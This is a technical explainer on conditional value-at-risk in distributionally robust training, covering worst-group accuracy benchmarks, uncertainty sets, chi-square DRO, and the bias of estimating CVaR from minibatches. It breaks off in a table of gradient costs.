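# Conditional value-at-risk in distributionally robust training, and why an unrestricted adversary is too pessimistic

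## Average loss, worst-case loss and the reweighting game

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to do well on a whole set of data distributions near the one that produced its training examples. Training becomes a game in which an adversary shifts weight onto the examples where the model does worst, and the model adjusts to lower the reweighted loss. In the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) version, the adversary may concentrate the weight on any subset containing a fixed share of the examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the general idea of DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

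### How a good average hides a bad group

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph or a comment, and predicts a label y. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on one example. In its simplest form, the zero-one loss, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Neural networks usually train on a smooth substitute that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The training distribution P is the source of the examples, and ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the n examples in hand:

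$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This is a sensible goal if future data also come from P. However, a group counts in the average only in proportion to its size.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of birds, 950 from a common group and 50 from a rare one. Model A misclassifies 10 of the common photographs and 30 of the rare ones. Model B misclassifies 47 common and 3 rare. Model A makes 40 errors in total (96% accuracy) and model B makes 50 (95%), so minimising the average zero-one loss selects model A. But on the rare group, model A is right 40% of the time and model B 94%. If the models are used where the two groups are equally common, model A's accuracy falls to about 69%, while model B's stays near 95%.

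This change of setting is a *subpopulation shift*: the proportions of the groups change and the data within each group do not. If P_g is the distribution of examples in group g, then

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g p_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g q_g P_g$$

with the same P_g in both sums and different proportions p and q. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmark datasets, separate this from domain generalisation, where the test data come from a source absent from training, such as a new hospital or a new camera trap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use the term more widely. Some of their cases fit the formula directly: one class or one attribute is scarce in training, or an attribute such as the background of a photograph goes along with the label in training and stops doing so at test time. They also include attributes that never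 occur in the training data at all, and no change of proportions can produce those.

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy on any single group. Under subpopulation shift, it is a lower bound on overall accuracy, because accuracy on the test distribution is the average of the group accuracies with weights q_g, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Whatever the new group proportions, model A's accuracy therefore cannot fall below 40%, and model B's cannot fall below 94%.

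That floor holds only as long as the contents of the groups stay fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also changes the mix of bird species inside a minority group, and most of the existing methods it compares lose a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

A low score on one group also doesn't necessarily mean that training neglected it. The group may be harder, or people may disagree more about its labels, a possibility that Koh and colleagues raise about comments that mention particular demographic identities. Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure. After training more than 10,000 models, Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, which is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, taken for the class where that share is lowest.

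### Four datasets

Gaps like model A's are common in practice, and the same few datasets recur in the research on them.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set deliberately places 95% of each kind on the matching background, so a network can score well by relying on the background. Bird type and background together make four groups, the largest being landbirds on land (3,498 of the 4,795 training images) and the smallest waterbirds on land (56). The test set splits each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure.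 To report an average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

As expected, a classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly identifies 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land. Some labels in the original dataset are wrong, and the 2025 paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets reports results on a corrected version too.

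**CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

**CivilComments** contains comments on online news articles, and the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic. In the version that Koh and colleagues prepared, annotators marked which of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Crossing each identity with the toxic and non-toxic labels gives 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group. In the test set, the groups range from 520 toxic comments mentioning other religions to 14,179 non-toxic comments mentioning women. Models typically fail by treating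 the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, the lowest accuracy is 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people.

**COMPAS** is a table of criminal justice records named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), journalists at ProPublica, compared the tool's predictions with what happened to more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They took people arrested in 2013 or 2014 and followed their later arrests to the end of March 2016, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Research on robust training uses the records to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) use 5,049 training records and four overlapping groups: White, Others, Male and Female.

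The table gives the test accuracies of ordinary ERM training.

| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 94.8% | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 16, overlapping | 92.2% | 56.0% | Koh and colleagues |
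| COMPAS | 5,049 | 4, overlapping | 69.3% | 68.8% | Zhai and colleagues |

On COMPAS, unlike the other datasets, average performance is poor and the worst group does only slightly worse, so a method that protects rare groups can improve little.

Figures from different papers are also hard to compare, even when the datasets share a name. Zhai and colleagues define 16 groups each for CelebA and CivilComments. With their networks and selection procedure, ERM reaches a worst-group accuracy of 53.9% on CelebA and 64.6% on CivilComments. Yang and colleagues list only 148,304 training comments for CivilComments. A gain of a few points is therefore meaningful only relative to a baseline from the same experiment.

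### The game and its weights

DRO replaces the average loss under one distribution with the largest average loss over a set of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The set 𝒬 is the *uncertainty set*, which operations researchers often call an ambiguity set. We can read the formula as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses parameters θ, and the adversary then chooses the distribution Q from 𝒬 that maximizes the expected loss. The learner's best choice is the θ that makes this maximum as small as possible.

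The outcome of the game depends on which distributions 𝒬 contains. If it contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice to make and the game reduces to ERM. If it contains every possible distribution over the training examples, the adversary puts all the probability on the example with the highest loss, so the other examples don't contribute to the objective. Useful uncertainty sets lie between these two extremes.

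Choosing a distribution Q is the same thing as choosing weights on the data. Write z for an example (x, y), and suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many possible examples. Multiplying and dividing by P(z) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \sum_z Q(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z P(z)\,\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{dQ}{dP}$$

The weight w(z) = Q(z)/P(z) is the density ratio. It is 2 for an example that is twice as likely under Q as under P, and 0 for one that has zero probability under Q. Its mean under P is always 1, because the sum of P(z) · Q(z)/P(z) is the sum of Q(z), which is 1. Conversely, any non-negative weights with mean 1 under P define a distribution Q. Q must give zero probability to any example that has zero probability under P, so the adversary can make a rare group common but cannot add a group that is missing from the training data.

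In the set of 1,000 bird photographs, an adversary can make the two groups equally common by giving each rare photograph a weight of 10 and each common one a weight of 10/19, or about 0.53. The mean weight is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10/19 = 1. The reweighting raises model A's loss from 0.040 to about 0.305 and model B's from 0.050 to about 0.055, so model B now has the lower loss.

### Limiting how far the weights may move

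The adversary needs a budget. Early uncertainty sets fixed a few properties of the distribution, such as its mean and variance, but very different distributions can share these, and Kuhn and colleagues explain that such sets always let in some implausible ones. A later approach, which they credit in part to Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, admits every distribution within a certain distance of the observed data. The distance is often an *f-divergence*, which averages a penalty f(w) for weights that differ from 1. The resulting uncertainty set is an f-divergence ball of radius ρ:

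$$\mathcal{Q} = \big\{\, Q \;:\; D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)] \le \rho \,\big\}$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Since f is convex and the weights have mean 1, the average penalty is never negative, and it is zero when all the weights are 1. A larger ρ lets the adversary choose from a larger set of weights.

Different functions f penalise departures differently. With f(w) = |w − 1|/2, the divergence is the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move. Making the two bird groups equally common moves 45% of the probability, since the rare group grows from 5% to 50%. Using f(w) = w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chi-square DRO uses f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, which penalises large weights heavily. The equal split has a chi-square divergence of about 2.1. Moving all the weight onto the rare group, so that its examples have weight 20 and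 the others 0, gives a divergence of 9.5. A chi-square ball of radius 3 therefore includes the equal split but not the distribution with only the rare group.

The formula does not refer to groups. A divergence depends only on how large the weights are and how much of the data carries them, so it stays the same if the adversary gives the same weights to different photographs. Suppose the radius is just large enough to allow 50 weights of 10 and 950 of 10/19. Putting the large weights on the rare group gives model A a loss of 0.305. Putting them on the model's 40 errors, which come from both groups, and any 10 other photographs raises the loss to 0.40 with the same divergence. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) makes the general point that the radius limits how much probability the adversary can move but does not restrict which sets of examples it can move probability between.

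In many applications, people chose this approach because it doesn't use groups. CVaR, which caps the largest weight instead of averaging a penalty, came from finance, where it measures the average loss of an investment over its worst outcomes. It is a *coherent* risk measure, meaning it satisfies a short list of axioms about how risks should combine and compare. Artzner and colleagues, whom Kuhn and colleagues cite, showed in 1999 that coherent risk measures are worst-case expectations over sets of distributions, so such a measure can serve directly as the objective of a DRO game.

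Machine learning researchers took up such objectives because they often do not know the groups in their data. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Hashimoto and colleagues that group membership can be hard to infer from the input, and that developers may not have identified every characteristic that needs protection. Training on the share of examples with the highest loss requires no group labels, only a guess at the size of the smallest group.

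## What the CVaR objective optimises

The guessed size of the smallest group is the *tail fraction* α, and CVaR at α is the average loss over the α share of the data with the highest loss. With α = 0.2, a model's CVaR is its average loss on the 20% of examples where it does worst.

CVaR is also the minimum of a simple function of one threshold, which makes it convenient to compute. It is also the value of a DRO game in which each weight has a cap, which explains why CVaR protects unlabelled groups. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) use both forms in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Some authors, especially in finance, label the tail by 1 − α, so their CVaR at level 0.8 is CVaR at α = 0.2 here.

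### The average over the tail

Suppose a model has these losses on ten examples:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 3.0

The mean is 0.8. At α = 0.2 the tail holds two examples, and CVaR is (3.0 + 2.0)/2 = 2.5. At α = 0.25 it holds two and a half, so we take the two largest losses in full and the third by half:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25} = \frac{3.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 \times 1.2}{2.5} = 2.24$$

The loss at the edge of the tail is the *value-at-risk* (VaR), the smallest value exceeded by at most an α share of the losses. Here it is 1.2 for both choices of α. VaR marks where the tail begins but does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. If the largest loss were 300 instead of 3.0, VaR would still be 1.2, but CVaR at α = 0.2 would be 151.

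The word "conditional" is misleading here because it suggests the average loss given that the loss is beyond the threshold. At α = 0.25, the losses strictly above 1.2 average 2.5, and the losses of at least 1.2 average about 2.07. The CVaR is neither of these, because it counts the example with loss 1.2 by half. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) explain in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* that CVaR is in general a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. Here, that is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.24.

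An integral handles the fractions automatically:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(\ell)\,du$$

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition but rounds the number of tail examples up to a whole number when estimating CVaR from a sample. That would give 2.07 in the example. The difference is negligible when the tail contains thousands of examples.

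### Replacing the tail with a threshold

Computing the tail average directly requires finding the largest losses, and these change whenever the parameters change. There is a way around this that comes from portfolio management:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

Here η is a threshold, and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) base their method on this formula in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*.

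Raising η by a small amount δ increases the first term by δ and reduces the second by δ/α times the share of losses above η. This lowers the total while more than an α share of the losses lie above η, and raises it once less than an α share do, so the total is smallest when η is the VaR. The minimum value is the VaR plus 1/α times the average excess over it, which equals the average loss in the tail.

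The table gives the value of the expression in braces for the ten losses.

| Threshold η | α = 0.2 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| 1.2 | 2.50 | 2.24 |
| 1.6 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At α = 0.2, every threshold from 1.2 to 2.0 minimises the objective, because any of them separates the two largest losses from the other eight. At α = 0.25, only 1.2 minimises it.

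The learner can minimise over θ and η together. For a fixed η the objective is an ordinary average over examples, so CVaR training resembles ERM with a modified loss and one extra parameter. If the loss is convex in θ, the combined problem is convex in θ and η. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that their method finds the VaR while optimising CVaR, and that a portfolio with low CVaR necessarily has low VaR too. For portfolios, the calculation often reduces to linear programming. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002), a later paper, covers distributions that put a positive probability on single values, as every finite sample does.

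In the threshold form, examples with losses below η contribute nothing to the objective. The model can therefore improve or get worse on them without changing the objective, as long as their losses stay below η. If the eight smallest losses in the example all rose to 1.2, the mean would rise from 0.8 to 1.46, but CVaR at α = 0.2 would remain 2.5.

Training with CVaR can also distort a model's predicted probabilities. With the usual log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the average loss is smallest when the model reports the true probabilities. Löhr and colleagues prove that the average excess over a threshold generally lacks this property. In their example, an input has one of two labels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The prediction that minimises the average excess is then about 0.61 and 0.39. At 0.61 the log loss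 on the common label is exactly 0.5, which adds nothing to the excess, and shifting the remaining probability to the rare label lowers its loss from 1.61 to 0.93. The average log loss rises from about 0.50 to 0.59. The output of a CVaR-trained model is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often each label occurs.

### The adversary with a cap on each weight

In the language of DRO, CVaR is the outcome of a game with a very simple rule. The adversary may give each example any weight between 0 and 1/α, provided that the mean weight is 1:

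$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \max_{w} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] \;:\; 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; \mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1 \Big\}$$

At α = 0.2 the cap is 5. The adversary does best by giving weight 5 to each of the losses 3.0 and 2.0 and weight 0 to the rest, which makes the mean weight 1 and the result (5 × 3.0 + 5 × 2.0)/10 = 2.5. At α = 0.25 the cap is 4. The two largest losses get weight 4 each and the loss of 1.2 gets the remaining weight of 2, so the result is (12 + 8 + 2.4)/10 = 2.24. The loss of 1.2 gets half the maximum weight, which matches the tail average, where that example also counted by half.

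*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) uses the fact that, when αn is a whole number, every allowed weighting is a mixture of uniform distributions on subsets of exactly αn examples. A mixture can't have a higher expected loss than its worst component, so the adversary can always maximise the expected loss by weighting one subset uniformly. For ten examples and α = 0.2, it picks the pair with the highest average loss from the 45 possible pairs.

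It takes one line to show that the capped game and the threshold formula agree in general. For any threshold η and any allowed weights w,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)] \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)_+] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]$$

The equality holds because the mean weight is 1, the first inequality because the weights aren't negative, and the second because of the cap. So the adversary's weighted loss E_P[wℓ] can't exceed the threshold expression, whatever η is. If η is the VaR and the adversary gives the maximum weight to every loss above it, no weight to any loss below it, and any remaining weight to losses exactly equal to it, both inequalities become equalities. The maximum over weights therefore equals the minimum over thresholds, and with these weights E_P[wℓ] is the average loss over the worst α share.

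At α = 1 no weight may exceed 1, and since the weights must average 1 they all equal 1, so CVaR is the mean and training is ERM. Lowering α raises the cap on the weights, which enlarges the uncertainty set, so CVaR never decreases. For the ten losses it is 0.8 at α = 1, 1.42 at α = 0.5, 2.24 at α = 0.25, 2.5 at α = 0.2 and 3.0 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1 the tail is a single example, so lowering α further changes nothing. For a general distribution, CVaR approaches the largest loss as α goes to 0, or more precisely the *essential supremum*, the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability zero.

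### What CVaR guarantees for an unlabelled group

Let a group g make up a share p_g of the data, with p_g at least α. Write P_g for the distribution of its examples, P_rest for the distribution of all the others, and R_g(θ) for the group's *risk*, meaning its expected loss. Then

$$P = p_g P_g + (1-p_g)P_{\text{rest}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dP_g}{dP} \le \frac{1}{p_g} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

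The density ratio of P_g never exceeds the cap, so P_g is one of the distributions that the adversary may choose. The worst choice is at least as bad as this one:

$$R_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$$

The argument doesn't depend on which group is chosen, so it holds for every model and for all sufficiently large groups at once, including overlapping groups and groups no one has thought of. If the smallest group that matters is 5% of the data and CVaR at α = 0.05 is low, every group of at least that size has a low expected loss.

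The risk of a group whose share p_g is below α can exceed the CVaR. In the ten-loss example, the single loss of 3.0 forms a group with a 10% share and exceeds the CVaR of 2.5 at α = 0.2. If losses are never negative, such a group's risk is at most α/p_g times the CVaR, which is 5.0 here, so the bound weakens gradually as the share shrinks.

However, the bound is often far from the actual risk of any group. In the example of the 1,000 bird photographs, with zero-one loss and α = 0.05, the true share of the rare group, the tail holds 50 photographs. Model A makes 40 errors, so its CVaR is 40/50 = 0.80, while its error rate on the rare group is 0.60. Model B makes 50 errors, which fill the tail, so its CVaR is 1.00, although its worst group has an error rate of only 0.06. For model B, the bound guarantees only that no group's error rate exceeds 100%. CVaR also ranks model A above model B, even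 though model B has the much lower worst-group error rate.

The worst 5% of examples need not be a group in any useful sense. Model B's errors, for example, are on 47 common birds and 3 rare ones. The inequality is tight only if the worst group and the tail coincide, as they do when every example in a group with an α share of the data has a higher loss than every example outside it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, expect a bound of this kind to be tight when everyone within a group has the same loss. They also describe the opposite case, where a group does well on average but has a small tail of members with high losses. If that tail is about as large as the smallest group, training focuses on a group that already does well on average.

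### Chi-square DRO, a more pessimistic relative

Hashimoto and colleagues used chi-square DRO rather than CVaR itself, because it was simple to optimise and did better in their experiments than other f-divergence balls. The radius ρ of the chi-square ball limits the average of (w − 1)²/2 but does not separately cap any single weight.

The threshold trick works here as well. The first two steps of the earlier argument carry over unchanged. For the last one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces the cap:

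$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)_+] \le \eta + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}$$

Because the mean weight is 1, E_P[w²] is 1 plus the average squared deviation, so it is at most 1 + 2ρ. Minimising over η gives the *dual* form, which is an exact equality:

$$\max_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} \Big\}$$

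In chi-square DRO, as in CVaR, losses below the threshold η contribute nothing. CVaR weights all examples above the threshold equally, whereas the chi-square adversary weights each in proportion to its excess loss ℓ − η, so an extreme loss counts for more than a moderately high one. Zhai and colleagues show that when the radius ρ is small enough for the threshold to lie below all the losses, the chi-square risk is the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses. For the ten losses with ρ = 0.5, the risk is 0.80 + 0.93 = 1.73.

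To protect groups with a share of at least α, both papers use a radius that amounts to ρ = (1/α − 1)²/2 in this notation. Zhai and colleagues then obtain the ordering

$$\max_g R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le\frac{1}{2}(1/\alpha-1)^2} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

where α is the share of the smallest group. The first inequality is the group guarantee. For the second, it is enough to show that every weighting with a cap of 1/α also fits inside the chi-square ball. A weight at the cap differs from 1 by 1/α − 1, so the average squared deviation is at most (1/α − 1)². This step needs α ≤ 1/2, because a weight of zero differs from 1 by 1, and for larger α that is the bigger deviation. The condition holds automatically if at least two of the groups do not overlap, since the smaller of them is then at most half of the data.

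The radius in the published ordering is much larger than it has to be. Weights between 0 and 1/α with mean 1 satisfy E_P[w²] ≤ (1/α)E_P[w] = 1/α, so their average squared deviation from 1 is at most 1/α − 1. A radius of (1/α − 1)/2 therefore covers the entire CVaR uncertainty set, for any α. In the bird example with α = 0.05, this is 9.5, exactly the divergence that results from moving all the weight onto the rare group. The published radius squares 1/α − 1, which gives 180.5. That is large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on 3 of the 1,000 photographs.

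For the ten losses at α = 0.2, CVaR is 2.5. With the smaller radius of 2, the chi-square risk is about 2.59, and the three largest losses receive weights of about 6.3, 3.1 and 0.6. With the published radius of 8, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst example, and the risk is 3.0. Hashimoto and colleagues give a dual with a still larger constant, √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²), which corresponds to twice the published radius. Their dual is still an upper bound on the group risks, but a looser one.

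These constants matter less in practice than they seem to, because Hashimoto and colleagues suggest tuning η. For a fixed η, the learner only has to minimise the average of (ℓ − η)₊², and the constant drops out. Still, the same nominal α corresponds to different degrees of pessimism in CVaR and chi-square DRO, which complicates comparisons between them.

### Groups that shrink because a model serves them badly

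Hashimoto and colleagues studied what happens when a company repeatedly retrains a model on data from its own users. Their motivating case is a speech recogniser that works badly for people with minority accents. Some of those people stop using it, so the next training set contains fewer of them, and the next model may serve the remaining ones even worse. The paper calls the initial performance gap *representation disparity* and its growth over time *disparity amplification*.

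The model of this loop has a single update rule for the expected number of users λ_k in group k:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Here b_k is the number of new users who join group k each round, and ν is the retention function, the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's risk rises. Suppose the fraction who leave equals the error rate, so that ν(R) = 1 − R, and that two groups each gain 1,000 users per round. If their error rates stay at 10% and 40%, their sizes settle at 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 and 1,000/0.4 = 2,500. The second group then supplies half of the new users but only a fifth of the training data, so ERM gives it a fifth of the weight.

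Even a fair start can be unstable. In one of the paper's examples, the model estimates a single number θ for two groups, one with the value −1 and the other with the value 1. The loss is (θ − Z)², where Z is the user's value, and retention is e^(−loss). With equal groups, θ = 0 gives both the same loss. But a small random surplus in one group pulls the average towards it, which lowers that group's loss and raises the other's, so more of the other group leaves. New arrivals work against this drift. The paper derives a condition for when the drift outweighs the effect of new arrivals, and this example meets it, with a value of 4 against about 3.4. The only other fixed points are the two groups' means.

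Chi-square DRO breaks the loop by bounding the risk of every group above a minimum size. If that bound stays low enough in each round, enough members of each group stay to keep the group above the minimum size in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove this under their model of retention but concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice, so the support for DRO over repeated rounds comes mainly from two experiments.

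The first experiment is a simulation with two groups of 1,000 points, in which a logistic regression classifier must separate two labels. One boundary works well for both groups, but the best boundary for one group alone is only 50% accurate on the other. Under ERM, accuracy starts high for both groups, but on most runs the group that has become the minority rapidly loses accuracy after about 300 rounds. Under DRO, the minority group's accuracy holds at about 80%, and it stays at about 75% even when that group is 1% of the data. The DRO model used an assumed smallest group size of 20%, but the results were qualitatively the same for any assumed size below 50%.

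The second experiment tested autocomplete systems with human users. The systems predicted the next word from the previous one and were trained on 366,361 tweets that earlier work had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. The researchers used five mixes, ranging from 10% to 90% African-American English, and trained an ERM and a DRO version on each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. Each combination of system and dialect had 50 workers, for 1,000 responses in all.

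The researchers fed these answers into the update rule to simulate how the user base would develop. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 with DRO, compared with 3.7 with ERM, and retention was 0.85 instead of 0.7. Results for the majority were slightly worse with DRO. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not observe the loop itself. Workers were assigned a dialect they did not necessarily speak, and the long-run dynamics were calculated from one-off survey answers. Satisfaction also didn't track the training loss closely. Minority-dialect users were more satisfied than the majority in the end, and the workers' comments suggest that they valued completion of slang more than of common words.

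Hashimoto and colleagues called the method unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers, such as those for loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss examples that DRO emphasises may not match any demographic group with a history of unfair treatment. Later research on robust training has nevertheless used COMPAS as a benchmark.

Classical robust statistics protects an estimate from bad data by giving less influence to the points that fit worst, whereas DRO gives those points more. A minority group that the model serves badly and a set of corrupted examples can both appear as a cluster of high losses, and without group labels the loss alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

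## Estimating and training the CVaR loss from finite data

The CVaR objective averages only the losses above its threshold, so most of the data contributes little to estimating it. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, a CVaR estimate is an average over 100 losses. Training makes this shortage worse because each step usually uses only a small random batch.

### How little of a batch lies in the tail

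Neural networks train by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the learner draws a batch of n examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest) and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. With the threshold form of CVaR and a fixed η, the gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\ell_i > \eta\}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

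If η is the value-at-risk, only about αn of the n examples contribute, and the formula multiplies each of their gradients by 1/α. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difficulty of training on CVaR to these two facts.

At α = 0.01, a batch of 128 contains 1.28 tail examples on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, and the parameters then don't move at all. Suppose that every tail example has the same gradient g in some coordinate, so that the only randomness is the number K of tail examples in the batch. The estimate is then Kg/1.28. Its mean is g, as it should be, and its variance is

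$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha n}\,g^2 = \frac{0.99}{1.28}\,g^2 \approx 0.77\,g^2$$

The standard deviation is about 88% of the gradient, even though the tail examples all have the same gradient. More generally, if no single gradient is larger than G, the variance is at most G²/n for ERM and G²/(αn) for CVaR. The CVaR bound is 100 times as large here, so matching the ERM bound for 128 examples would take a batch of 12,800. Some algorithms enlarge their samples during training to keep the variance down, and *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) explains that these samples typically have to grow faster when the tail is narrower.

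### Computing CVaR inside each batch

Levy and colleagues don't carry a threshold from one step to the next. They compute the CVaR of each batch separately:

1. Draw n examples at random from the training data.
2. Compute their losses under the current parameters and sort them.
3. Starting from the largest loss, give each example a weight of 1/(αn) until the weights add up to 1. The last example takes whatever remains, and if αn is below 1, the worst example takes all the weight.
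4. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss, holding the weights fixed.
5. Move the parameters against this gradient and draw a new batch.

In a batch of 128 at α = 0.01, the worst example gets a weight of 0.78 and the second worst gets 0.22. These weights sum to 1, so the batch gradient is never larger than the largest single-example gradient, despite the factor 1/α in the loss. But 28% of batches contain no example from the true 1% tail, and in those the method trains on two examples from outside it.

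As a result, the average CVaR of small batches is too low. Let F_S(η) be the threshold expression for a batch S, and let F_P(η) be the same expression for the whole distribution. For any fixed η′, the minimum of F_S is at most F_S(η′). Averaging over batches gives E[min F_S] ≤ E[F_S(η′)] = F_P(η′). This holds for every η′, including the best one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(S)\big] = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\min_\eta F_S(\eta)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\eta \mathbb{E}_S\big[F_S(\eta)\big] = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P)$$

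The gap arises because the threshold is chosen separately for each batch to minimize the CVaR objective on that batch's losses, while the true CVaR uses one threshold for all the data. For the ten losses of the previous section, the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.5. If we draw batches with replacement, the average batch CVaR is 0.80 for single examples, 2.02 for batches of five and 2.20 for batches of ten.

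When the batch size n is small enough that αn is at most 1, the method minimises the expected maximum of n losses. With batches of 100, setting α to 0.01 or to 0.001 therefore makes no difference. With batches of one, the method is ERM.

For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P) - \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(S)\big] \;\lesssim\; B\,\min\Big\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}\Big\}$$

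Halving this bound requires a batch four times as large. The bound is tight for losses that take only two values. Suppose 1% of examples have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0. The true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 1, but the average estimate from batches of 128 is 0.65. If the losses are spread smoothly around the value-at-risk, the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

### The cost of a given accuracy

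For convex losses, Levy and colleagues work out how many gradients the learner must compute to bring the model's CVaR within ε of the lowest possible. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and its last column uses α = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and a training set of N = 1,000,000 examples.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, for comparison | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |
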